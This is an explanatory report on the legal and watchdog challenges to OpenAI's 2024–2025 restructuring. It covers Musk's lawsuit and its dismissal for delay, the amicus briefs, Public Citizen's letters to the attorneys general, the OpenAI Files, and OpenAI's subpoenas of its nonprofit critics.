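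The remedies that Meta and Musk sought call for the most caution. Meta wanted a halt that would have left a competitor short of money, and Musk wanted an auction in which he would be a bidder. OpenAI cited a 2024 study in which Musk's company xAI scored 0 out of 5 for managing the risks of its technology. OpenAI chose that study because it helped its case, but a poor safety record would be a serious objection to any buyer of a charity devoted to safe AGI. The independent critics wanted control to stay with the nonprofit, or the assets to go to charities with no ties to OpenAI. Either remedy might have helped OpenAI's rivals by slowing it down, but neither would have given them any part of OpenAI.

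### Did the rivals damage the independent critics?

OpenAI had some basis for suspecting that rivals were behind the opposition. Meta had endorsed Musk, Musk had invited Zuckerberg to join his bid, and the coalition had used the bid's price. On a call with nonprofit groups that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested that they were "funded by our competitors" and asked them to "reveal themselves", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*. OpenAI also sent subpoenas to look for such links. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who received one, said he had no documents of the kind OpenAI wanted.

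Groups can share an aim without one directing the other, and the timing counts against the idea that Meta started the opposition. Public Citizen had sent Bonta a follow-up letter by June 2024, six months before Meta wrote to him.

Many of the independent critics also kept their distance from Musk. Page Hedley said that some of the open letter's signers distrusted him, and Geoffrey Hinton was glad to have a way to oppose the plan that didn't involve Musk. Others gave reasons unrelated to any competitor's interests. Nisan Stiennon, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, told the Associated Press that OpenAI deserved credit for being controlled by a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, and that this duty "precludes giving up that control".

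The association with Meta and Musk still gave OpenAI an easy reply to its other critics, and it encouraged people to see a question of charity law as a quarrel between billionaires. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that demonstrators outside the courthouse during the 2026 trial carried signs describing ordinary people as the real losers. It also quoted Dorothy Lund, a Columbia law professor, who called the situation "a funny microcosm" of a time when companies run by "people like Musk and Altman", rather than a government-led project, are developing such an important technology. There is less evidence that the association deterred officials. Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, kept negotiating about the nonprofit's control for months after OpenAI's lawyers had complained about competitors.

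Musk's lawsuit also gave the independent critics things they couldn't have obtained alone. Encode and the former employees had a case in which to offer their briefs. To show how investors were pressing OpenAI to change its structure, the open letter's signers could quote OpenAI's own description of the investors' conditions from its counterclaims against Musk.

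## What did the courts make of the critics' arguments?

No court decided whether OpenAI's restructuring betrayed its charitable purpose. The critics' arguments reached a judge only through *Musk v. Altman*, which Elon Musk filed in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2024. His case depended on the narrower question of whether his own donations had created a charitable trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called that question a "toss-up" in March 2025. The court never answered it, because a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

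### Musk's request and Encode's brief

By November 2024 Musk, Shivon Zilis and xAI were making 26 claims against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. They also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant, because he had not replied to their request to join them as a plaintiff. The claim that mattered most to the campaigners was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had given money on the understanding that OpenAI would use it for charitable purposes. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had instead used it to build a business.

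A full trial was years away, so the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the restructuring until the case was over. A plaintiff must normally show that they are likely to win, that they will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that fairness between the two sides favours it, and that it serves the public interest.

Encode, a youth-led group with about 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, asked to advise the judge on the public interest in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024). It supported only Musk's request to stop the restructuring and took no position on his antitrust claims. Its lawyer was Tyler Whitmer, who later helped write Not for Private Gain. Musk agreed to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Encode stated that no party's lawyers had written any of the brief and that no outsider had paid for it.

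Encode first argued that the public has a strong interest in AI safety. It cited a statement, signed by Altman, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and a survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. It then argued that the restructuring would make AI less safe. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe no duty to members of the public who would gain from its stated benefit. Encode asked how such a company could legally keep OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and start helping it. Encode somewhat overstated the problem, because a PBC's directors may sometimes put the public benefit ahead of profit, though the public couldn't make them do so.

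Encode cited a text message that OpenAI had published two weeks earlier while arguing with Musk. In the message, sent in October 2022, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode pointed out that the nonprofit's board could not do this once it had given up control. It also quoted Altman's remark that AGI would "get built exactly once", and concluded that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing its say in how that happened. Not for Private Gain made a fuller version of this argument four months later.

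Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell didn't sign the brief, but they backed it in statements that Encode (2024) published alongside it. Hinton said that letting OpenAI drop its promises when they became inconvenient would send "a very bad message" to other AI developers. Russell said the board was giving up "its own reason for existing".

The judge accepted Encode's brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She didn't mention it in her ruling, so it is unclear whether the brief influenced her.

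### The ruling of 4 March 2025

In the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused the injunction. She found almost no evidence for Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund rivals. She found the charitable-trust claim harder to decide.

Musk had donated more than $44 million according to the judge, or $38 million according to press reports of the later trial. He had no contract or other document setting terms for the gifts, so he relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman described a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied "Agree on all". In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders committed to the nonprofit. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

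The judge called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence it had sought Musk's money on these terms. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company. She concluded that either side might win, which was not enough for an injunction. OpenAI later argued that Musk's direct donations ended in 2017, so Altman's emailed reassurance that September may have come too late to set the terms of most of the money.

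In *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025), Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law at Delaware Law School, said that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from converting. She compared Musk to a parent, who can't choose whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. But California's courts don't always require a formal contract. The judge cited a state ruling that courts prefer to treat a gift with terms attached as a trust rather than as a conditional gift, which the donor could take back if the recipient broke the condition.

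Gonzalez Rogers then considered what would follow if Musk's donations had created a trust, and was much more sympathetic to the critics' case. In that case, she found, stopping a breach would be in the public interest, and fairness would favour the plaintiffs because Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a business causes irreparable harm. Meta had complained about this use of tax-deductible gifts in December 2024, and the California coalition would do so in April.

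All of this depended on whether a trust existed. Some commentators made the ruling sound more favourable to Musk than it was. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), took the judge to mean that there "might well be a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan. That is fair only as a statement of possibility. The judge found Musk's right to sue sufficient at this stage and refused to dismiss the claim on that ground, although Booth attributed the denial of the injunction largely to doubts about that right. The confusion is understandable, because both Musk's right to sue and his chance of winning depended on whether he had created a trust.

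The ruling also shows why Encode's brief could not have changed the result. The brief addressed the public interest, but Musk lost because he had not shown that he was likely to win. Encode relied on the special duty described in *Oberly v. Kirby*, which exists regardless of what Musk and Altman wrote to each other. But Musk, as the plaintiff, needed a claim that he was entitled to bring.

The judge still thought the question important enough to decide quickly. She offered a trial in the autumn of 2025 on the charitable-trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, if the parties put everything else on hold. Michael Dorff, who would sign Not for Private Gain the next month, called the ruling "a big win" for Musk. He argued that a pending trial was a serious obstacle for OpenAI, partly because its directors might be personally liable if they went ahead with the conversion and a court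 later found it illegal. Two months later OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, though it didn't attribute the decision to the lawsuit. The trial didn't take place until the spring of 2026, about six months after OpenAI completed the restructuring.

### Who may enforce a charity's duties?

Musk and Zilis also accused OpenAI of self-dealing, which means transactions in which a charity's directors have a financial interest of their own. California's Corporations Code lets the attorney general sue over these. If the attorney general is a party to the case, the following may also sue:

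- the charity itself, or a member acting in its name
- a director
- an officer
- a person to whom the attorney general has granted relator status

The judge dismissed the claim because Musk and Zilis were former members of OpenAI's nonprofit, and she held that only current members could bring it. Encode, the California coalition and the former employees were not entitled to bring it either. She let Musk continue with the charitable-trust claim, following a modern legal trend that allows a settlor, the person who creates a trust, to sue to enforce it. Only donors who can show that their gifts created a trust can sue on this basis.

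Relator status would have got around these limits, but Bonta's office refused it to Musk and Zilis on 14 April 2025. In a letter quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that their request did not serve the public interest of Californians. She added that a relator should generally have no personal stake in the outcome, but Musk appeared to want "the charitable assets for his own use". OpenAI's lawyers gave the letter to Gonzalez Rogers the next day, attached to their *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

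Musk's bid for the nonprofit's assets had therefore damaged his chance of speaking for the public. He answered that the office had misunderstood his lawsuit and mischaracterised his group of investors (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI*). He had some reason to complain about the words "for his own use", since his group had offered to pay $97.4 billion, but a bidder still has a personal interest in what happens to the assets. In June the office declined to reconsider. Noble wrote that no statute provided for reconsideration and that she was replying only "as a courtesy" (MLex, 2025, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*).

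The refusal was not a ruling in OpenAI's favour, as Bonta's office was still investigating the company itself. Six months later, the office obtained conditions from OpenAI. In California, anyone who wants to enforce a charity's duties on the public's behalf needs the attorney general's agreement. A coalition of charities could have avoided the objection about personal stakes, but it would still have had to persuade the office that a private lawsuit would serve the public better than the state's review.

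### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025, three days before that refusal, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School asked the court to accept a brief opposing OpenAI's request to dismiss Musk's lawsuit. The brief came from twelve people who had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Richard Ngo and Jacob Hilton. Most had worked in safety research or policy. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes their central claim, that a nonprofit that agreed to lose its controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission".

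Encode had relied on published documents, but the former employees could describe what OpenAI had told its staff. In their brief, they called the nonprofit's control "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy. OpenAI also used that control in recruiting, particularly with people who worried about AI safety. Some of these recruits turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would keep the company to its principles, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. The former employees also cited Altman's assurance to the Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity, not investors.

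The former employees were especially concerned about the Charter's promise to assist a safer project. They argued that this promise would no longer be credible if for-profit shareholders controlled OpenAI. Shareholders would lose money by helping a competitor, so they would want OpenAI to "race ahead to catch up", perhaps with less attention to safety. This is a prediction about incentives, and the former employees had no special knowledge of what future shareholders would do. Their evidence about recruiting is stronger, because people who turn down other jobs because of a promise have given something up for it.

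One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added his own three-page declaration. He accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of agreements that barred departing staff from ever criticising the company, and called him "a person of low integrity". Markov had come to believe that OpenAI used the Charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic people, and that the Charter did nothing to restrain the company. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that OpenAI did not directly address these allegations.

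Markov worked for Anthropic by then, which gave OpenAI a reason to question his motives. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". OpenAI's statement that day pointed out that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic.

Markov's declaration appears to conflict with the brief it accompanied. The twelve called nonprofit control a fundamental safeguard worth keeping, while Markov thought the Charter had provided "no real check" on OpenAI's growth. Both can be true if the nonprofit had real legal powers that its directors failed to use. On that view, the court should preserve those powers and someone should make the directors use them, which is roughly what Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to do.

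### Why the judge refused it

Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief in a footnote to her order on the requests to dismiss the case. She wrote that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve. The stage of the case explains much of her refusal. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid legal claim. More facts from outsiders don't help with that decision, even if they are true and important.

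Encode seems to have succeeded because it filed at a better moment. A judge has to consider the public interest before granting an injunction, so polls and policy arguments had some relevance in December 2024 that they would not have had in April. In *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested instead that Encode had succeeded because it offered a perspective on AI safety rather than first-hand facts. Another objected that Encode had quoted opinion polls, which aren't legal arguments either.

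The judge was looking for help with the law, but the former employees offered the kind of information a witness gives at trial, where the other side can ask questions. The refusal therefore isn't a finding that they were wrong.

However, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the former employees' brief in a letter to Bonta on 15 May 2025 to defend the 2019 restructuring. They repeated its description of nonprofit control as "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent" and as a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the mission. The quotations were accurate and supported OpenAI's claim that the 2019 structure protected its purpose. But the twelve former employees had praised that structure to stop OpenAI from replacing it, and the lawyers were defending its replacement. OpenAI could say that the nonprofit would still be in control under its May plan, although the critics disputed that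 this was the same kind of control.

### The verdict of May 2026

The trial lasted three weeks. The remaining claims were that OpenAI had breached its charitable trust, that there had been unjust enrichment, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charity, Altman removed from the board, and the for-profit structure undone. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. By the time of the trial, the lawsuit had also given OpenAI a way to subpoena its nonprofit critics, and testimony at the trial revealed business dealings that campaigners later took up.

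The jurors never reached that argument. The first question on their form was whether Musk had sued in time, and on 18 May they took less than two hours to decide that he had not, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, and he sued in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had created the for-profit company in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to decide the timing question herself before trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

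The jury's verdict was advisory and did not bind the judge. She adopted it as the court's own finding the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court was already hearing evidence on damages when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict. Musk's expert had been testifying for about an hour, attributing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

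Lawyers on both sides overstated what the result showed. William Savitt, for OpenAI, called the decision "substantive" and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". He was right that the jurors had to judge some facts, since they must have rejected Musk's account of when his claim arose or when he learned of it. But missing a deadline does not show that a claim lacks merit. The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a trust, whether OpenAI was still the "mission-driven organization" Savitt described, or whether Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor, as Savitt alleged.

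Molo correctly said that there was no finding on breach of charitable trust. He also thought the evidence for a breach was strong and that Musk would have won if the jury had considered it, but he was Musk's lawyer. In March 2025, before hearing any witnesses, Gonzalez Rogers thought the question could go either way. She later let the claim go to trial, but that did not decide whether there had been a breach.

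A verdict for Musk would not have settled the independent critics' main question either. It would have established that his gifts came with legal obligations, and perhaps that Altman and Brockman had broken them. But the open letter's signers and the California coalition relied on duties that an attorney general can enforce even if no donor attached conditions to a gift. A finding about Musk's delay doesn't affect those duties.

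Molo said that Musk planned to appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and had "a substantial amount of evidence" for its answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeal courts are much more willing to correct a judge's mistake about the law than to overturn a jury's finding of fact. Even if Musk persuaded them that he had sued in time, they would have no verdict on the charitable trust to review, and that question would still need a trial.

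## What did watchdog groups document?

The trial took place after the restructuring closed, so most of the evidence available in 2024 and 2025 came from outside groups. Public Citizen began writing to California's attorney general in January 2024, almost a year before OpenAI announced its plan. In June 2025 two smaller watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, gathered hundreds of sources on one website. The groups made a good case that commercial interests had gained influence over OpenAI's nonprofit. They couldn't show what the nonprofit's claim on the business was worth or why its board had agreed to change that claim, because OpenAI kept the relevant documents private.

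### Public Citizen's first letters

Public Citizen sent six letters between January 2024 and September 2025. All six went to California, and the last two also went to Delaware.

Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, set out the main argument in *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* on 9 January 2024. He asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI's nonprofit had failed to carry out its purposes, which would allow Bonta to ask a court to dissolve it. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board had tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman. Microsoft, the main investor, had offered jobs to Altman and everyone else at the company, and it later received an observer's seat on the board. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the dismissal had been about the board's ability to supervise the company. Weissman concluded that if directors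 lost their seats for trying to do their job, the nonprofit was "the subordinate partner".

He admitted that OpenAI's new arrangements were not completely clear. An observer has no vote, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had removed Altman, stayed on the board. But the board's defeat was Public Citizen's best evidence, and every later letter depends on it.

On 5 March Public Citizen (2024) also raised concerns about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman legally owned. The fund had reportedly put $5 million into Figure, a robotics company that was also agreeing to develop AI models with OpenAI. OpenAI had described Altman's ownership as temporary, but it had lasted for more than a year. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached it. The group argued, as Musk had in his newly filed first lawsuit, that directors with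 little technical expertise and an interest in profits might delay that decision to preserve Microsoft's access.

In June Weissman turned to safety. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on long-term safety, had resigned in May, and OpenAI had disbanded their team less than a year after forming it. Weissman also listed Altman's investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. When OpenAI announced a partnership with the discussion site Reddit, Reddit's share price rose 10% and Altman's stake gained $69 million. OpenAI said its chief operating officer had led the talks and that its independent directors had approved the deal. Altman had reportedly also stayed out of talks about buying electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company he chaired. Boards normally handle conflicts of interest this way, so although these examples show why OpenAI needed independent directors,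 they are not evidence that it lacked them.

### A price for control, and nobody to negotiate it

By September 2024 news organisations were reporting that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. In Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, Weissman estimated what that control was worth. He put the control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to run a company, at 20% to 30% of the company's value. Investors were about to value OpenAI at $150 billion, so he estimated that control was worth at least $30 billion. He thought the true figure should be higher because the new owners would be free to pursue profit and the nonprofit would lose its right to profits above the caps.

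This rule of thumb comes from ordinary takeovers, and OpenAI was not an ordinary company, but officials could reapply it as OpenAI grew. In May 2025 Public Citizen guessed that a fair payment "probably now approaches $100 billion". At the latest valuation of $300 billion, the same percentages would have given $60 billion to $90 billion.

Weissman also wanted conditions on AGI. OpenAI would pay for an independent panel of experts, which would define AGI, receive reports from the company twice a year and report to Bonta. Weissman saw a "strong argument" for transferring the technology to the State of California once the panel decided OpenAI had built AGI. At a minimum, OpenAI would have to license it to the state and federal governments free of charge. Weissman conceded the idea was "unorthodox and complicated".

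Public Citizen made its best argument in *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* on 17 December 2024, ten days before OpenAI published its plan. It argued that if the nonprofit was going to sell control, someone had to bargain for the highest price, and the nonprofit's board couldn't do so. Altman was a director of the nonprofit and also ran the business that would be paying it. The chairman, Bret Taylor, had confirmed that the board had discussed giving Altman shares. OpenAI had also reportedly promised new investors that the nonprofit would give up control within two years, which meant that the nonprofit had conceded control before anyone discussed the price. An outside valuer would not solve this if OpenAI hired the valuer.

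Even an honest and independent-minded board would have been in a weak position if it had already promised to sell. Unlike most of the group's case, this argument doesn't require agreement about what happened in November 2023.

The sixth letter, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, followed on 12 September 2025, a day after Taylor announced the nonprofit's $100 billion stake. Weissman urged both officials to reject the plan. The nonprofit would appoint the company's directors and probably be its largest shareholder, so the managers would answer to almost nobody else, and to no one at all if they controlled the nonprofit in practice. Weissman also proposed a minimum payment for the lost profit caps, equal to OpenAI's current value of about $500 billion minus its estimated value with the caps in place. This was a sensible method, but nobody outside OpenAI knew enough about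 the caps to apply it.

### How far the letters prove their case

Much of Public Citizen's correspondence relies on the inference that, since OpenAI behaved like a commercial company, its nonprofit must have lost control. In December 2024, Public Citizen wrote that there was "virtually no evidence" of the nonprofit putting its mission first since Altman's return. But the directors may have believed that commercial success served the mission, as OpenAI's lawyers maintained. Zico Kolter later testified that a board committee had asked OpenAI to delay models, which shows that the board could restrain the company without the public hearing about it.

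The group also described OpenAI's purpose carelessly. As late as September 2025, it quoted a founding document that committed OpenAI to research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI had replaced its purpose clause in 2020, and the new one doesn't mention financial return. Weissman didn't mention the change, though he could have argued that it was improper, as the California coalition did.

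Weissman's June 2024 letter has a different weakness. Toner had said that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Weissman thought the most likely explanation was that managers feared the board would block or slow the release. Toner was a director at the time, so her account is first-hand evidence that nobody told the board in advance, but it isn't evidence of the motive. Managers may have failed to foresee how important ChatGPT would become.

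### The OpenAI Files

Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, spent about a year collecting public information about OpenAI. He published it with the Tech Oversight Project on 18 June 2025 and called it an "archival project", according to Field's *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. The collection has more than 200 sources, including accounts from dozens of former employees, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

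The two groups organised *The OpenAI Files* (2025) under four subjects: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. They also recommended changes, including keeping the profit caps and vetting leaders more strictly. The quality of the evidence varies considerably, as the sources for four findings show.

- **The mission's priority.** The groups set two of OpenAI's own announcements side by side. In March 2019 OpenAI said that it had designed its new company to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it proposed a company that would have to "balance" the two. OpenAI had dropped other parts of the December plan by June 2025, but its lawyers had just confirmed this one to Bonta, so the finding is solid.
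- **Silence agreements.** In May 2024 a journalist at Vox who had seen OpenAI's exit agreement reported that it barred departing staff from ever criticising the company, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. This is strong evidence of what OpenAI demanded, though not of which executives knew. It also helps explain why so few former employees had spoken publicly before then.
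- **Safety and "shiny products".** The groups quoted Leike's remark that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It comes from a series of posts on X that Weissman had already quoted at length in June 2024. The posts also contain a more specific complaint, that Leike's team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI could have checked that against its own records. The remark about products is the opinion of someone who had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders over priorities.
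- **Rising profit caps.** OpenAI later arranged for the first investors' cap of 100 times their money to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Files Reveal Power Struggles, Investor Pressure, and Broken Promises* (2025). That is a poor source for the terms of a contract, because the outlet had ChatGPT summarise the website.

A hypothetical investor who put in $1 million could at first receive up to $100 million. If the account of the rising cap is right, that limit would be about $619 million after ten annual rises of 20%, and an investment growing less than 20% a year would never catch up with it. This would support the California coalition's suspicion that the caps were "entirely theoretical", but it would also weaken the critics' claim that the nonprofit gave up something extremely valuable when OpenAI removed them.

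Very little in the Files was new. The groups selected the material, made the charts and added a best guess at OpenAI's corporate structure. This was useful because a journalist or a state lawyer could now find in an afternoon what had taken Johnston a year to collect. But the Tech Oversight Project promoted the Files as an "investigative report". Its director, Sacha Haworth, also stated as settled fact that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members", when this was an accusation by people who had clashed with him. Toner had accused him of giving the board inaccurate information on multiple occasions.

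The two groups said they had received no funding or other help for the Files from Musk, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. They didn't name their donors in that statement, so readers could not check the claim.

### Seven questions for OpenAI

According to Encode AI, more than 100 people and organisations signed the critics' joint letter of August 2025, including over 50 professors and nine former OpenAI team members. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig, Toner, the actor Stephen Fry, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

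The signers wrote that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom", as quoted by Al-Sibai, in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*. Public Citizen had made the same complaint about the nonprofit's bargaining position eight months earlier. The letter's seven questions covered:

1. whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put its mission first
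2. what powers the nonprofit would keep
3. whether the nonprofit's directors had financial conflicts of interest
4. whether profits above the caps would still go to humanity
5. whether OpenAI would sell AGI commercially
6. whether it would honour its Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project
7. what the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the business contained

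OpenAI did not respond publicly when the letter came out, but it answered some of the questions indirectly over the next three months. In September Taylor confirmed that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October Obsolete made public a copy it had obtained of the new company's charter in *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, and reported that the profit caps were gone. By then the restructuring was complete, so the public learned these terms too late to influence them.

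OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for not publishing the restructuring terms, because it was still negotiating them with both attorneys general. But the existing operating agreement was already in force, so the negotiations don't explain why OpenAI kept it private.

### What became of the complaints

The Files and the August letter addressed the public and OpenAI, while other documents asked officials to act. The table lists the main complaints and requests that officials received before the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025.

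| Who | Official body | Date | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | California's attorney general, and Delaware's from December 2024 | January 2024 to September 2025 | Dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to independent charities | Neither office did this |
| Musk and Zilis | California's attorney general | By November 2024 | Permission to sue in the state's name | The office refused in April 2025 |
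| Meta | California's attorney general | December 2024 | Block the restructuring | Bonta agreed not to object, on conditions |
| EyesOnOpenAI coalition | California's attorney general | April 2025 | Sue OpenAI and move the assets to independent nonprofits | Bonta met the coalition but did not sue, and the assets stayed where they were |
| Not for Private Gain's signers | Both attorneys general | April and May 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control and the mission first | The nonprofit kept a weaker form of control |
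| The Midas Project | Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Before the restructuring closed | Examine conflicts of interest under federal tax rules | No public decision |

The Midas Project filed a complaint with the IRS, which Bonta's office had said was the right place for questions about OpenAI's tax exemption. The complaint alleged that Altman's roles in both the nonprofit and the business broke federal tax rules. The news summary *IRS Complaint Alleges OpenAI CEO Conflicts Threaten Nonprofit Status* reports that it also named Taylor and D'Angelo as directors with financial ties to companies that worked with or benefited from OpenAI. The IRS generally keeps its handling of such complaints confidential, so its silence doesn't show whether it took this one seriously.

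Nobody in the table got everything they asked for, but Public Citizen may have had some influence on what officials examined. It addressed its letters of March and June 2024 to Bonta and Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general. Lamerdin wrote California's letter of 6 December 2024 to OpenAI, The Markup reported. He had been receiving the group's evidence for nine months, but newspapers had also described the plan by then, so he had other reasons to write. In Delaware, Jennings said in May 2025 that she would check whether the nonprofit "retains appropriate control" of the business, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). Public Citizen had been asking California much the same question since January 2024.

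### What outsiders could not see

Public filings were least helpful on financial questions. When Public Citizen first wrote to Bonta, the nonprofit's latest tax return showed assets of about $18.5 million, while a planned sale of employees' shares valued the business at $86 billion. Fortune (2024) noted the low value the next return gave the nonprofit. Neither return showed what control of OpenAI, or a right to its future profits, was worth. Weissman wrote in January 2024 that he didn't know the size of the nonprofit's share, and he still didn't know eight months later.

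Leaks and former staff revealed more about how OpenAI treated its employees and safety teams. But most of these witnesses had left before the board considered the December 2024 plan, so they could not describe the board's reasoning. The board's comparison of alternatives, its valuations and its investors' exact terms remained private. The attorneys general could demand these records, but California would not discuss its ongoing investigation. The watchdogs could therefore give officials good reasons to investigate, but they couldn't check what the officials found.

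OpenAI rarely disputed particular facts. It declined to comment on the Files, according to Field, and did not answer The Markup's questions on the record. When it replied to critics, it usually offered an innocent explanation, as it did for the Startup Fund and the Reddit deal. Its silence doesn't prove the watchdogs right, since a company facing several lawsuits and two state investigations has good legal reasons to say little. But it left readers without a detailed rebuttal. OpenAI was more interested in who was funding its critics, and it later subpoenaed the Midas Project.

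## Why did OpenAI subpoena its nonprofit critics?

OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk or another competitor was paying for the campaigns against its restructuring. Between August and October 2025, its lawyers used Musk's lawsuit to send subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits. Some requests were about Musk, but others covered anything the groups had written about OpenAI's structure, whether or not Musk was involved. No public evidence shows that he paid for any of these groups' campaigns against the restructuring.

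### Who received the subpoenas

Field (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed receiving subpoenas in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that NBC News reached the same number.

| Group | When OpenAI's demand came | Known part in Musk's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Early August 2025, with a second subpoena for its general counsel, Nathan Calvin | Filed an amicus brief in December 2024 |
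| The Midas Project | 19 August, with a second subpoena for its founder, Tyler Johnston | None |
| Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI | August for its president, Max Tegmark, and 2 October for the institute | None |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | By September | None |
| San Francisco Foundation | By 20 October | None |
| Ekō, a campaign group with an online petition about OpenAI | By 20 October | None |
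| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | By 20 October | Filed no brief, but its founder, Tyler Whitmer, was Encode's lawyer for the December 2024 brief |

### What OpenAI asked for

In an October post on X, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, shared the list of requests to Encode and said people could judge for themselves what it was about. The blogger thezvi transcribed all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*.

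Five of OpenAI's requests concerned links between Encode and Musk, and some of these also named Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI asked about Musk's role in founding Encode, his donations to it, their messages about OpenAI, any coordination of Encode's advocacy, and his involvement in the critics' open letter of August 2025. A sixth request concerned Musk's $97.4 billion offer or any other attempt to buy OpenAI.

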